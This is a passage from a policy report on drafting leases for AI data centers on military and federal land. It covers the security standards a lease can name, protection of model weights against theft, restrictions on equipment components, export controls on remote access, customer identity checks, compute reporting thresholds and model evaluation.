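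Escorts improve security only if they understand the work they are supervising. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. Americans with clearances, called digital escorts, entered the commands for them, and many lacked the skill to recognize a harmful command. Microsoft then stopped using engineers in China for this work. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* covers the cloud provisions of the fiscal 2026 defense bill, which bars citizens of countries of concern from administering Pentagon cloud systems, even under supervision. That ban does not extend to a private data center on Pentagon land, so a landlord agency has to copy it into the lease.

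Repair crews take equipment off the site, and manufacturers often want failed parts back under warranty. A failed storage drive may still hold a readable copy of a model, so the lease should require the operator to destroy failed drives on site and log their serial numbers. The lost warranty claims would cost very little compared with the value of the weights.

Insiders are the hardest people to stop because they have already passed the checks. In October 2026, TechSpot reported the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. In November, Ifeng reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights and that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the device could have captured plans, passwords or the names of people worth bribing, even if the engineer never went near a data center.

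A lease that secures only "the premises" would not cover that meeting room. The AI developer's researchers will mostly work in offices hundreds of miles away, and some will be able to open the weights from their desks. The lease can cover those offices indirectly by allowing connections to the site's weights only from rooms and devices that meet the same standard. The AI developer also needs to promise to report suspected insider cases at any of its offices if the person had access to the site.

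### Standards a lease can name

Naming an existing standard is quicker than writing a new one, and auditors will already know how to check compliance with it. Four government standards come up most often in this setting, all written to protect the government's own information.

| Standard | What it protects | Who can obtain approval | Use against theft of commercial weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 705 | Rooms for intelligence information | Owners with a government sponsor | Stops intruders and eavesdroppers, not network theft |
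| Impact Level 6 | Pentagon data classified up to secret | Cloud providers with a Pentagon sponsor | Strong, but only for models inside the classified cloud |
| FedRAMP High | The most sensitive unclassified government data | Cloud services for federal agencies | Useful controls, if the lease extends them to weights |
| Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification | Unclassified defense information | Defense contractors | Useful controls at the upper levels, with the same condition |

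Intelligence Community Directive 705 governs the rooms where people read and discuss intelligence material. Its technical rules cover walls, doors, locks, alarms, soundproofing and, where an inspector thinks it necessary, shielding against stray electronic signals. Builders must follow a construction security plan, and people inside normally may not carry phones. An AI developer could use such a room for meetings or for the consoles that control the weights. But the physical rules won't stop a thief who logs in over the network, and building a whole data hall to this standard would be expensive for the protection it adds.

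Impact Level 6 is the Pentagon's level for cloud systems that hold secret information. These systems connect to the military's secret network instead of the public internet, and their administrators hold clearances. This is probably the strongest protection in the table for a model's weights. But an AI developer that sells to the public needs systems its customers can reach, so this level suits little besides the classified side of an Army campus.

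FedRAMP High requires about 400 controls from a NIST catalog. They include rules on access rights, encryption, logs, backups, staff screening and responses to break-ins. A government cloud with this approval would be a reasonably secure place to keep model weights. But the approval applies only to a specific cloud service, so a company could hold it for one product and run its training cluster next door under much looser rules.

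The Army's November 2026 request includes the Pentagon's contractor certification, which has three levels. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements. Level 2 has 110, taken from another NIST list, and Level 3 adds 24 more to protect against skilled and persistent attackers such as foreign intelligence services. If a lease requires "certification" without stating a level, the tenant might have to meet only the 15 basic requirements.

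None of the four is designed to address the theft of a private company's weights, but a drafter can still borrow from them. The lease can require the lessee to apply the FedRAMP High controls or the Level 3 requirements to every system that stores or runs a model, and can define model weights as protected information. It should require compliance and an independent audit rather than official approval, because the government may refuse to assess a system that holds none of its data.

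Congress has begun to fill the gap for models that the government buys. The fiscal 2026 defense act required the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, including model weights, and to add that framework to its contracting rules. The finished framework may provide better lease language than anything in the table, but a landlord agency would again have to write it into the lease.

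### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known security scale made specifically for weights. It lists 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, and groups possible attackers by their resources. Each security level (SL) describes a system that would probably stop one group and all weaker ones.

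| Level | Strongest attacker it would probably stop | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker working alone for a few weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or a company insider | $1 million |
| SL4 | A state's hackers in an ordinary operation | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

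With the scale, an agency can decide which attackers it expects and choose the matching level. A list of controls alone doesn't show which attackers the lease is meant to guard against. RAND gave example measures for each level, but it didn't write an auditable standard, and no official body certifies that a site has reached SL4. If a lease simply requires "SL4", the parties may disagree about what that means. The drafter should state the level as the aim and attach a list of measures that the lessee must take.

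RAND judged in 2024 that no AI developer could reach SL5 without years of work and help from national security agencies. A year later, the industry was still aiming lower. When Anthropic tightened protection for its weights in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminals and ordinary insiders, but not state programs that target the company specifically. These judgments are old for this field, and the models have since become far more valuable to steal.

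Work on SL5, the highest level, picked up in 2025. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, though mainly for military and intelligence use. The SL5 Task Force, a group of specialists, began working out which features of such a site take longest to build, so that developers could prepare them before they needed full protection. This is useful to a landlord because walls, shielding, cable routes and the distance to the nearest road, unlike passwords and software, are very hard to change after construction. An agency could require the lessee to build a hall that can be upgraded to SL5, and leave the upgrade for a later decision.

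In June 2026 Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana proposed a Pentagon program to build and test prototypes of data centers that resist attacks by nation-states, and of computers that can run a model without letting anyone extract or alter its weights (Houchin, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). They would use cryptography to verify that only authorized work was running. The Pentagon would also have to find out whether existing security frameworks are good enough for AI that supports classified work, and estimate the cost of building or retrofitting such sites. It is not clear whether the House adopted the amendment.

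The request for cost estimates suggests that Congress has no reliable figure yet. The building for Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus costs $2.2 billion. If hardening added 20 percent, which is only an assumption, the lessee would pay another $440 million, or about 5 percent of the whole $8.2 billion project. Strict security also slows people down, and if it left the computing equipment idle for an extra 5 percent of the time, the lessee would waste $280 million worth of equipment. Construction costs may therefore matter less than delays to an AI developer whose researchers want to try new ideas every hour.

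SL5 also looks more feasible for training than for serving users. A hall used only for training can run with very few outside connections, while one that serves millions of people needs constant traffic in and out, and an attacker could try to exploit any of those connections. Requiring SL5 across a commercial campus seems unrealistic in 2026. A lease could fairly require SL4 where the lessee stores or trains the most capable models, a lower level elsewhere, and a building that can support higher levels.

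### Making weights slow to steal

A physical limit on outgoing data deserves its own clause in the lease because an inspector can check it with a meter. Model weights are a very large file, so the limit slows a thief who copies them over a network and gives more time to notice the theft.

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary for a data center. If the hardware caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, the same theft takes about nine days.

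The cap works less well at a busy site. Suppose the computers send the public a million short pieces of text a second, at about four bytes each. That takes 32 megabits a second. A thief who used the whole connection could move the file in just under three days, but the service would stop and someone would notice. A thief who used a tenth of the traffic would need about a month and might well go undetected. Serving images and video takes far more capacity than serving text and would make the cap almost useless.

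Developers also move weights for legitimate reasons, such as when they train a model on one campus and serve it from another. The lease should require these transfers to use a separate link that stays off until two named people approve its use. Anthropic's 2025 measures included limits on outgoing traffic and two-person approval, so at least one large developer has found them workable.

The lease could also require a register of every complete copy of a model's weights on the site. RAND recommended storing weights on a few closely watched systems and cutting the number of people with access. Both measures are cheap compared with new walls, and they are probably the best first request for an agency with little bargaining power.

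### Components and the Mills amendment

A hostile manufacturer could alter a circuit board or its built-in software before delivery so that outsiders can get into the machine or shut it down. In June 2026 Representative Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, persuaded the House Armed Services Committee to address this risk in the defense bill for fiscal 2027. Mother Jones describes his measure as the only provision regulating data centers on military bases to make it into the committee's bill.

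Under the text that the House Armed Services Committee (2026) published, the secretary of defense could not sign an enhanced use lease unless it prohibits certain equipment. The lessee, "any sublessor" and the operator could not install or run data equipment with a significant component made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The same would go for a component from a company based in one of those countries or subject to its jurisdiction. Significant components include:

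- printed circuit boards that an existing defense purchasing law covers
- chips with features of 14 nanometers or smaller, or with the three-dimensional transistors of most advanced chips
- any other component with a unique function that the secretary considers a national security risk

The amendment has no waiver and no transition period. It applies only when the secretary enters into a lease, so it apparently would not cover a lease signed before the bill becomes law. That could matter at Fort Bliss and Dugway, where the Army has been negotiating since March.

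The wording also refers to a "sublessor", a party that rents space out, which on these sites is usually the lessee itself. Mills probably meant the sublessee, the party that rents space from the lessee. As written, the wording may not bind an AI developer that rents a hall and installs its own servers there, unless the developer also counts as the operator. The phrase "subject to the jurisdiction of" could be read so broadly that it excludes an American or Taiwanese manufacturer because it has a factory in China, even for parts it makes elsewhere.

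The Army objected at once. A senior official told reporters that American industry does not yet make some of the necessary components, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026). Mother Jones quotes another Army statement that called the measure an "unworkable standard" that would drive more than $1.3 billion in private capital away from Army land. An Army official quoted by Federal News Network wanted Congress to encourage companies to build on secure federal land instead of creating barriers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, similarly argued that import limits being considered in a separate defense spending bill would harm the supply chain when production is already expensive, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Congressional Restrictions Would Limit AI Development, Pentagon Claims*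 (2026).

Manufacturers of American circuit boards support the amendment. *Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components* (Quesada, 2026) quotes the head of their trade association as saying they "stand ready to build" secure supply chains. The association's members would gain from a ban on their main competitors. The statement also implies that these supply chains are not yet finished, which is consistent with the Army's complaint.

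The Army seems right about the supply of circuit boards. China makes around half of the world's boards and the United States only a few percent. The most advanced AI chips are less of a problem, since they mostly come from Taiwan. The $1.3 billion figure is harder to interpret. Even a 200-megawatt campus costs several times that, so the figure may include only early spending. The Army's objection to a rigid ban doesn't show that the risk is small.

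A more selective lease could start with the parts that run their own software and can communicate, such as network cards, routers, power controllers and the small management chips that let an administrator control a server remotely. The lessee would list where these parts come from, and the agency could reject a source. The requirement could extend to simple boards as other suppliers expand. Origin is only a rough guide to security, since an attacker can tamper with a part from an allied country during shipping. Inspecting samples and checking software updates would reduce some of that risk.

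#### Where the amendment stands

The House narrowly passed its version of the defense bill on July 22, according to MeriTalk. Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026) reported that this version included the Mills amendment. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version the week before, by a vote of 50 to 46.

The bill was not yet law in early December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported on December 3 that the Senate majority leader had taken a procedural step toward combining it with a measure to keep the government open past December 11. Negotiators had not released the text, so it is unclear whether the Mills amendment has survived. If Congress doesn't finish by early January, the bill lapses and the next Congress has to start again.

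An agency drafting a lease now should plan for either outcome. It can include the selective rule and require the lessee to meet any stricter component law Congress passes during the lease, even if that law does not cover leases already signed. Bidders will want to know who pays to replace banned equipment.

### Keeping the standard current for 25 to 50 years

A lease that names today's security standards will be out of date long before it ends. Companies replace AI chips roughly every five or six years, so a site leased for 50 years may see eight to ten generations of equipment. Attackers' methods will change at least as quickly. But a lessee cannot borrow against a lease that requires it to do whatever the agency asks, at any cost, until 2076.

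Adding "as amended" after the name of a standard solves only part of the problem. When the Pentagon issued its contractor certification rule in October 2024, it tied Level 2 to the second revision of the NIST list, although NIST had published a third revision that May. A lease that follows the certification can therefore lag behind the NIST list. Institutions can also change, as when the government renamed the AI Safety Institute within months of the January 2025 order, since revoked, that gave it a central role. An amendment can also weaken a standard, and "as amended" would then lower the lease's protection without any decision by the landlord agency.

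The following clause deals with these problems and divides the cost:

> (a) The Lessee shall meet the Security Standard in Schedule B, which treats model weights as protected information. A reference to a published standard means its latest version or its replacement, but no new version lowers the protection that this lease required at signing unless the Agency agrees in writing. (b) The Agency shall review the Security Standard every three years, and may do so sooner after a serious incident or a written warning from a federal security agency. It shall consult the Lessee and the approved lenders before it changes the Standard. (c) The Lessee shall carry out changes to staff checks, software and procedures within six months; changes to equipment when it next replaces that equipment, and within six years at the latest; and changes to buildings at the next major renovation, and within ten years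 at the latest. (d) The Lessee shall pay for any change that federal law also requires of comparable private data centers. It shall pay for all other changes up to the Annual Cap, 0.5 percent of the original cost of the buildings, adjusted for inflation. Unused amounts remain available for five years. (e) If an independent engineer finds that a change would exceed the amount available, the Agency shall fund the excess, credit it against rent where the law allows, accept a cheaper measure that gives similar protection, or postpone the change. (f) If the Secretary finds an immediate threat to national security, the Secretary may order the Lessee to disconnect named equipment or network links for up to 30 days. Clauses (b) to (e) do not apply to that order. (g) The Lessee shall include these duties in its contracts with the Operator, each AI developer, and each owner of equipment on the site.

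Paragraph (c) bases each deadline on the lifespan of whatever has to change. A new rule on circuit boards, for example, would apply to the next generation of servers, so the lessee would not have to scrap billions of dollars' worth of working machines. Lenders can plan around that schedule. But changes take longer, and a known weakness in a server could remain for years, so paragraph (f) lets the agency disconnect the server while the parties look for a repair.

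For Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, the cap in paragraph (d) would be $11 million a year, or 0.5 percent of the buildings' $2.2 billion cost. Five years of unused amounts would come to $55 million, which should pay for better cameras, new locks and extensive staff screening, but not for shielding every hall. If the lessee spent the full cap every year for 50 years, it would spend $550 million before inflation, a quarter of the building cost. Bidders can factor that amount into their offers, and the agency can choose a different percentage if the rents they offer are too low.

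The rule on comparable data centers comes from how governments often share the cost of new laws in long public contracts. If Congress orders every large data center to install a safeguard, the lessee's competitors pay for it too, so the lessee has no special claim to help. But if the agency wants something only because the site is next to a bomber base, the public benefits, and it is reasonable for the public to pay part of the cost.

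Paragraph (e) offers less than it appears to, because the agency may have no money to spend. An official cannot promise funds that Congress has not appropriated, and the $500,000 annual limit on payments under a military lease applies here too. Rent credits are easier, but the fair market value rule makes it legally safer for a military service to credit work that protects its own property than work that protects a private company's weights. The Energy Department has more flexibility where it leases under section 7256. A military drafter who expects expensive upgrades should ask for them as part of the original building, while bidders are still competing and can include the cost in their offers.

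## Controlling who uses the compute and for what

Guards, fences and staff checks do little about a customer who signs up online and trains a model from another country. The landlord agency has no contract with that customer and may never learn its name. To control who uses the computers, a lease has to bind companies beyond the tenant and cover computing time, which ordinary real estate clauses do not mention.

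### Companies that rented chips they could not buy

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have rented the same chips in other countries. The Wall Street Journal uncovered one such deal, according to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, rented 32 racks of servers in Indonesia with about 2,300 banned Nvidia chips, in a deal worth around $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it had found its Chinese customer, so it could have disclosed their intended use if asked. Telepolis also relays allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, trained their Qwen and Doubao models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers.

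Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. American investigators suspect it of also diverting the chips themselves to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

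Some of the renting took place inside the United States. In 2024 it emerged that ByteDance had rented advanced Nvidia chips from the American cloud company Oracle, according to ServerNews' *Безоблачно*. Chinese companies had also used Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds to reach restricted chips since at least 2023. These cases most closely resemble what could happen on a military base, where the lessee may be an American company with spare capacity and no legal reason to refuse such customers.

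### What federal law covers

Much of this renting was probably legal, at least as the government enforced the law at the time. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

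BIS abandoned much of that position on November 19, 2026, when a new rule took effect. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia, Iran, 19 other countries or Macau. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based in one of those places.

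The rule measures computing power in "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is 12 million TPP. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this into 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 758 of its older H100s. Foreign data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

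The same article points out that the rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because the chips there have not been exported. A Chinese company that wants to rent 400 B200s could therefore face a stricter rule in Malaysia than at an Army base in Texas. Sanctions would still keep out companies on the government's lists, but INF Tech's example suggests that a lessee could rent to a little-known startup without breaking any remote-access rule. The lease is the landlord agency's main tool for preventing such rentals.

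BIS may also lack the authority for parts of its rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had earlier pressed Congress for a law giving it power over remote access. This suggests that the department thought it needed one. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) published a statement to the same effect in December 2025, when the senator and his colleagues introduced their bill. If a court strikes down the rule, a lease that requires only "compliance with export controls" will lose its restriction, so the drafter should write the restriction out in full.

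The House passed the proposed law, the Remote Access Security Act, on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, but it had not become law by mid-November. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January. It would let BIS control a foreign person's access to a chip from anywhere other than the chip's location, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). That definition does not seem to require the chip to be abroad, so BIS could perhaps use it to regulate data centers in the United States. Before the bill could restrict anyone, BIS would have to write regulations, and the government would have to find that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*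 (2026).

No general federal rule requires American cloud companies to identify their customers either. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024 (Justia, 2024). It would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report deals that could let a foreign person train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and no final version appears to have followed.

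The proposal still has some legal basis. It relied partly on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which the president has extended to April 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). But a similar final rule would still leave gaps for a landlord agency, since it would cover only foreign customers. A barred company could rent the chips through an American subsidiary and present itself as a domestic customer.

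### Why a sublease clause misses most users

A typical ground lease forbids the lessee to sublet without the landlord's consent. A sublease gives someone the right to occupy a defined space and keep others out for a period, so OpenAI's 17 leases from SB Energy would probably count as subleases. A compute customer gets no such right. It never enters the building, the operator can move its work between machines, and its contract usually describes a service and says that the customer gains no rights in the property. The customer is more like a hotel guest than a tenant, so a ban on subletting probably doesn't require the operator to get the landlord's consent for each customer.

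Renting whole machines is also unlikely to count as subleasing. A company that rents 32 named racks for three years may have an equipment lease, but the racks are not part of the leased land and often belong to someone other than the lessee. A court would have to read "sublease" very broadly to include them. The contract might also describe the space around the racks as licensed rather than leased, to avoid needing the landlord's consent.

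The lease therefore needs its own definition of computing time, and the 2024 proposal offers a starting point. It covered any service, on shared or dedicated machines, that provides processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software of their choice, according to EIN Presswire's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024). But some providers let customers upload data and train a model with the provider's own software. Those customers might fall outside the definition because they don't choose the software. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* makes a similar criticism of the Senate bill, arguing that it defines cloud services too narrowly.

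### Wording for a compute access clause

As in the change-of-control clause, "Excluded Person" in the following clause means a party on a sanctions list, an adversary government, or a company that either of them controls. A schedule would name the Listed Countries.

> (a) "Compute Access" means the ability to run software on computing equipment at the Site, or to train, modify or copy an AI model there, from any location. It includes access under a lease, license, subscription or service contract, access without payment, and access to shared or dedicated machines. It does not include sending requests to a finished model that the user cannot modify or copy. (b) The Lessee shall not provide Compute Access to or for a Barred Customer, or allow anyone else to do so. A Barred Customer is an Excluded Person; a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in a Listed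 Country; a company controlled by any of these; or anyone who withholds the information that paragraph (c) requires. (c) Before giving a customer Compute Access, the provider shall verify the customer's identity, its owners, its source of payment and the person for whom it will do the work. If the customer will have more than 12 million TPP, counting linked sites and customers with the same ultimate owner, the provider shall check these facts against independent records, and the Lessee shall notify the Agency 15 days before access begins. The Agency may refuse the customer on national security grounds within that period. (d) No one may use Compute Access to develop weapons capable of mass casualties or to attack computer systems without their owners' permission. (e) The Lessee shall report customers' total chip-hours to the Agency each quarter, and shall report within 15 days any customer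 whose use passes 2.5 million chip-hours in a year and any training run that passes 10²⁵ operations. (f) The Lessee shall put these duties into its contracts with the Operator and with everyone who receives Compute Access, and shall require each of them to do the same in its own contracts. Every such contract shall give the Agency the right to enforce these duties, record the customer's consent to the disclosures they require, and allow the provider to suspend access immediately. (g) The Agency may terminate this lease if the Lessee knowingly breaches this clause or fails to suspend a Barred Customer within 24 hours of learning of it. A customer's deception of a provider that had made the required checks does not put the Lessee in breach.

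The words "to or for" in paragraph (b) come from the BIS rule. BIS reads them to cover a customer that is not restricted but trains models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Without "or for", a barred company could hire a consultancy in an allied country to rent the chips. BIS also treats providing models to a Chinese company as covered, so an agency that wants to be as strict as BIS could drop the exemption at the end of paragraph (a) for business customers, but it should keep it for ordinary chatbot users, who may number in the hundreds of millions.

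A drafter should avoid limits based on the share of a data center's business that comes from barred companies. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that in November 2026 Nvidia told data center operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. At a site with 60,000 chips, that could leave more than 29,000 for Chinese customers, about 13 times as many as INF Tech rented. BIS uses a similar test in an older rule, which it now reads as covering data centers where a restricted company uses more than half the computing power.

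The BIS rule also has an exception for computers used only to rank or recommend products and content, as on shopping and social media sites. The exception does little harm abroad, but a landlord agency has no particular reason to copy it. If it did, it would have to take the customer's word that the chips were never used for anything else.

Paragraph (c) lets a customer's access begin if the agency does not answer within 15 days. Under the change-of-control clause, by contrast, silence counts as a refusal, because a new owner is hard to remove. A late answer about a customer does the agency much less harm, because the provider can disconnect the customer in minutes. A lessee also cannot easily run a cloud business if each large sale has to wait for a federal office.

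### Who holds the information

The landlord agency starts with almost none of the information it needs to enforce these clauses.

| Clause | Who has the information | Whether the agency could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | The AI developer or compute customer knows the purpose; the operator sees power use, network traffic and how busy the machines are | A signed statement of purpose, yes; proof, rarely |
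| Consent to subleases | The lessee | Yes, because the lessee has to ask |
| Barred customers | Whoever sold the computing time knows the customer's name; the customer knows who is behind it | Names, if every contract requires them; a well-built front company may escape |
| Identity checks | The operator or cloud reseller that made them | Results, and files through an auditor |
| Flow-down | Each company has its own contracts | Copies with the prices removed |
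| Training-run reports | The AI developer knows the exact size; the operator can estimate it | Yes, if the lease requires a report |
| Model evaluation | The AI developer | Only with the developer's cooperation and a technical agency's help |

Permitted-use clauses tend to be broad because they describe buildings. A lease that permits "construction and operation of a data center" allows every kind of computing. Adding prohibited uses, as paragraph (d) does, mainly gives the agency and the provider grounds to act once someone discovers a violation. It does not reveal what a customer is doing, since a rack training a chemistry model looks much like one training a translator. The agency can also ask for a short description of each large customer's work and compare it with what the operator sees. A customer that claims to be running a website but keeps 2,000 chips fully busy for two months would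 need to explain the discrepancy.

The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) suggests several questions for identity checks, including who ultimately benefits from the work, where the customer's parent company is based, whether an intermediary is involved and whether the use has changed since installation. Lawyers at Morgan Lewis warn that customers' signed certifications may not satisfy regulators when the circumstances look suspicious, PYMNTS reported. The provider can compare the answers with company registers, the bank account that pays the bill and the places from which users log in. It should look more closely when, for example, a six-month-old company with four employees places a $100 million order.

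If a foreign data center declines to explain whom it serves, BIS presumes that the chip supplier knows of a violation until the supplier resolves the doubt. Paragraph (b) adapts this idea by treating a customer that withholds information as barred. The Commerce Department has also made customer checks a condition of permission to sell chips. A January 2026 Federal Register rule on chip sales to China requires buyers to screen their own users to prevent unauthorized remote access. A lease condition requiring customer checks would work in much the same way.

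Cloud resellers are the weakest part of the chain. Suppose the lessee rents a hall to an AI developer, the developer sells its spare capacity to a reseller, and the reseller sells it to 300 customers. Of these companies, only the reseller knows who the customers are. The duties have to pass through three contracts before they reach anyone who can carry them out. Under American contract law, an outside party can usually enforce a contract if the contract makes clear that the parties intended this, so paragraph (f) gives the agency that right. The agency can then act against the reseller without waiting for the lessee and the developer to sue in turn.

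Existing contracts for computing capacity may not give an operator the right to learn about its customers' customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). A lessee that signs a 20-year deal with its main user before the ground lease is final may have to pay for that right later. The agency should therefore publish the flow-down terms in its solicitation.

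The duties also need to continue after the first sale. Chip suppliers must now warn foreign recipients that switching to a restricted use later will require permission (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). On a leased site, the provider should repeat its checks every year and whenever a large customer changes owners.

Customers can also split their work between sites. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers," meaning sites that share work over a network as if they were one, and paragraph (c) does the same. Without this rule, a customer at Portsmouth could stay under the threshold on the federal land while using many more chips on the private land next door. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several foreign sites to consider keeping restricted customers' computing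 separate from everyone else's. A landlord agency should want to know about any such separation, because it would show where the restricted customers are.

### What 5 percent of a site can train

Even a small share of a large site can train a substantial model. Suppose a 100-megawatt site holds 60,000 chips and one customer rents 5 percent of them, or 3,000. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the customer can perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

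The assumptions combine a chip count that suits the older H100 with a processing rate that suits the newer B200. In the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training, the H100 peaks at about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and the B200 at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵. A training run typically achieves 30 to 50 percent of the peak, so a useful rate of 10¹⁵ is realistic for the B200 but not for the H100. But newer chips use more power, and Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply that a 100-megawatt site would hold about 42,000 current chips rather than the assumed 60,000.

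| Assumptions | Chips on the site | Chips rented (5%) | Useful operations per chip per second | Total in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60,000 | 3,000 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| H100s at 40 percent of peak | 60,000 | 3,000 | 0.4 × 10¹⁵ | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Current racks | 42,000 | 2,100 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

Some AI developers now train in 8-bit arithmetic, which could roughly double these totals. The original figure is therefore a little high for a current site under cautious assumptions and somewhat low under generous ones, but it is accurate enough to set a threshold.

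The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The customer in the original example would pass that level in 39 days. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶, and the customer would reach less than a quarter of that in 90 days. Reaching 10²⁶ in 90 days would require about 13,000 chips, or a fifth of the site. The whole site could reach it in under three weeks.

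INF Tech's 2,300 chips were about as many as the 5 percent customer in the last row rents. At the same useful rate, they would pass the European threshold in about 50 days. A reporting rule set at 10²⁶ could miss a deal of that size for more than a year, so paragraph (e) uses the European threshold. The customer would also have far more than 12 million TPP, so paragraph (c) would bring the deal to the agency's attention before it started.

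An operator cannot easily count a customer's operations, but it can count chip-hours, because it bills for them. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 10²⁵ operations take about 2.8 million chip-hours. The trigger in paragraph (e) is slightly lower, at 2.5 million. The customer in the original example uses 6.5 million. The operator can apply the trigger using its invoices, without looking at anyone's code or data.

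A customer can use many chip-hours either by training a model or by serving one to the public, so many reports will concern ordinary businesses, and the provider would have to ask the customer which it is doing. The threshold will also need to change as chips improve. If the next generation is three times as fast, a customer could pass 10²⁵ operations with fewer than a million chip-hours and file no usage report. The threshold should therefore go into the schedule that the agency reviews every three years.

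The size of a training run is only a rough measure of its danger. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The 3,000 chips would reach that threshold in a little over nine hours. An agency concerned about biological risks could add this lower threshold, but it would have to rely on customers to disclose their training data.

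### Evaluating the models

An agency can learn from a report on a training run how large a model is, but not what it can do. The agency could require tests, as Executive Order 14141 would have done. The AI developer has the model and usually knows its weaknesses best, while a base's real estate office has neither the access nor the skill to test it. The lease would have to name a technical body to do the testing, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute), and that body would have to agree.

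The technical body cannot test a model before it is trained, but it can review the plan, the developer's previous model and the results that would make the developer stop. It can test saved versions during a long run, and the finished model before it is widely used. Testers can do much of this testing by sending the model questions over a secure connection, so the developer does not have to hand over the weights.

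The lease should also specify what happens after a bad test result. A landlord could forbid the developer to run the model on the site until the developer adds safeguards and the model passes a second test. The landlord has less power elsewhere, because the developer could copy the weights to a private data center and release the model from there, unless it has promised not to in a direct agreement with the agency. Most AI developers would probably resist giving a landlord that much control over their main product. An agency with several bidders to choose from might still get a developer to promise to test its models before release. The developer would decide whether to release them, but the government would at least be warned of a bad result.

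### Privacy, trade secrets and lost business

Customers could reasonably object to a federal agency keeping a list of everyone who rents computing power. The list could reveal that a drug company is entering a new field or that a newspaper is analyzing leaked documents. In addition, 18 U.S.C. 2702 generally bars companies that offer computing services to the public from giving customer records to a government agency without legal process, unless the customer consents. If a lease required the provider to disclose names without customers' consent, the provider might be unable to obey both the lease and the statute, so paragraph (f) makes consent part of each customer's contract.

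The agency can also ask for less information about smaller customers. For those below 12 million TPP and 2.5 million chip-hours, the provider would report only totals under paragraph (e) and would not disclose names. A startup that rents eight chips would still have to show the provider who it is and who owns it, but no federal official would see its file.

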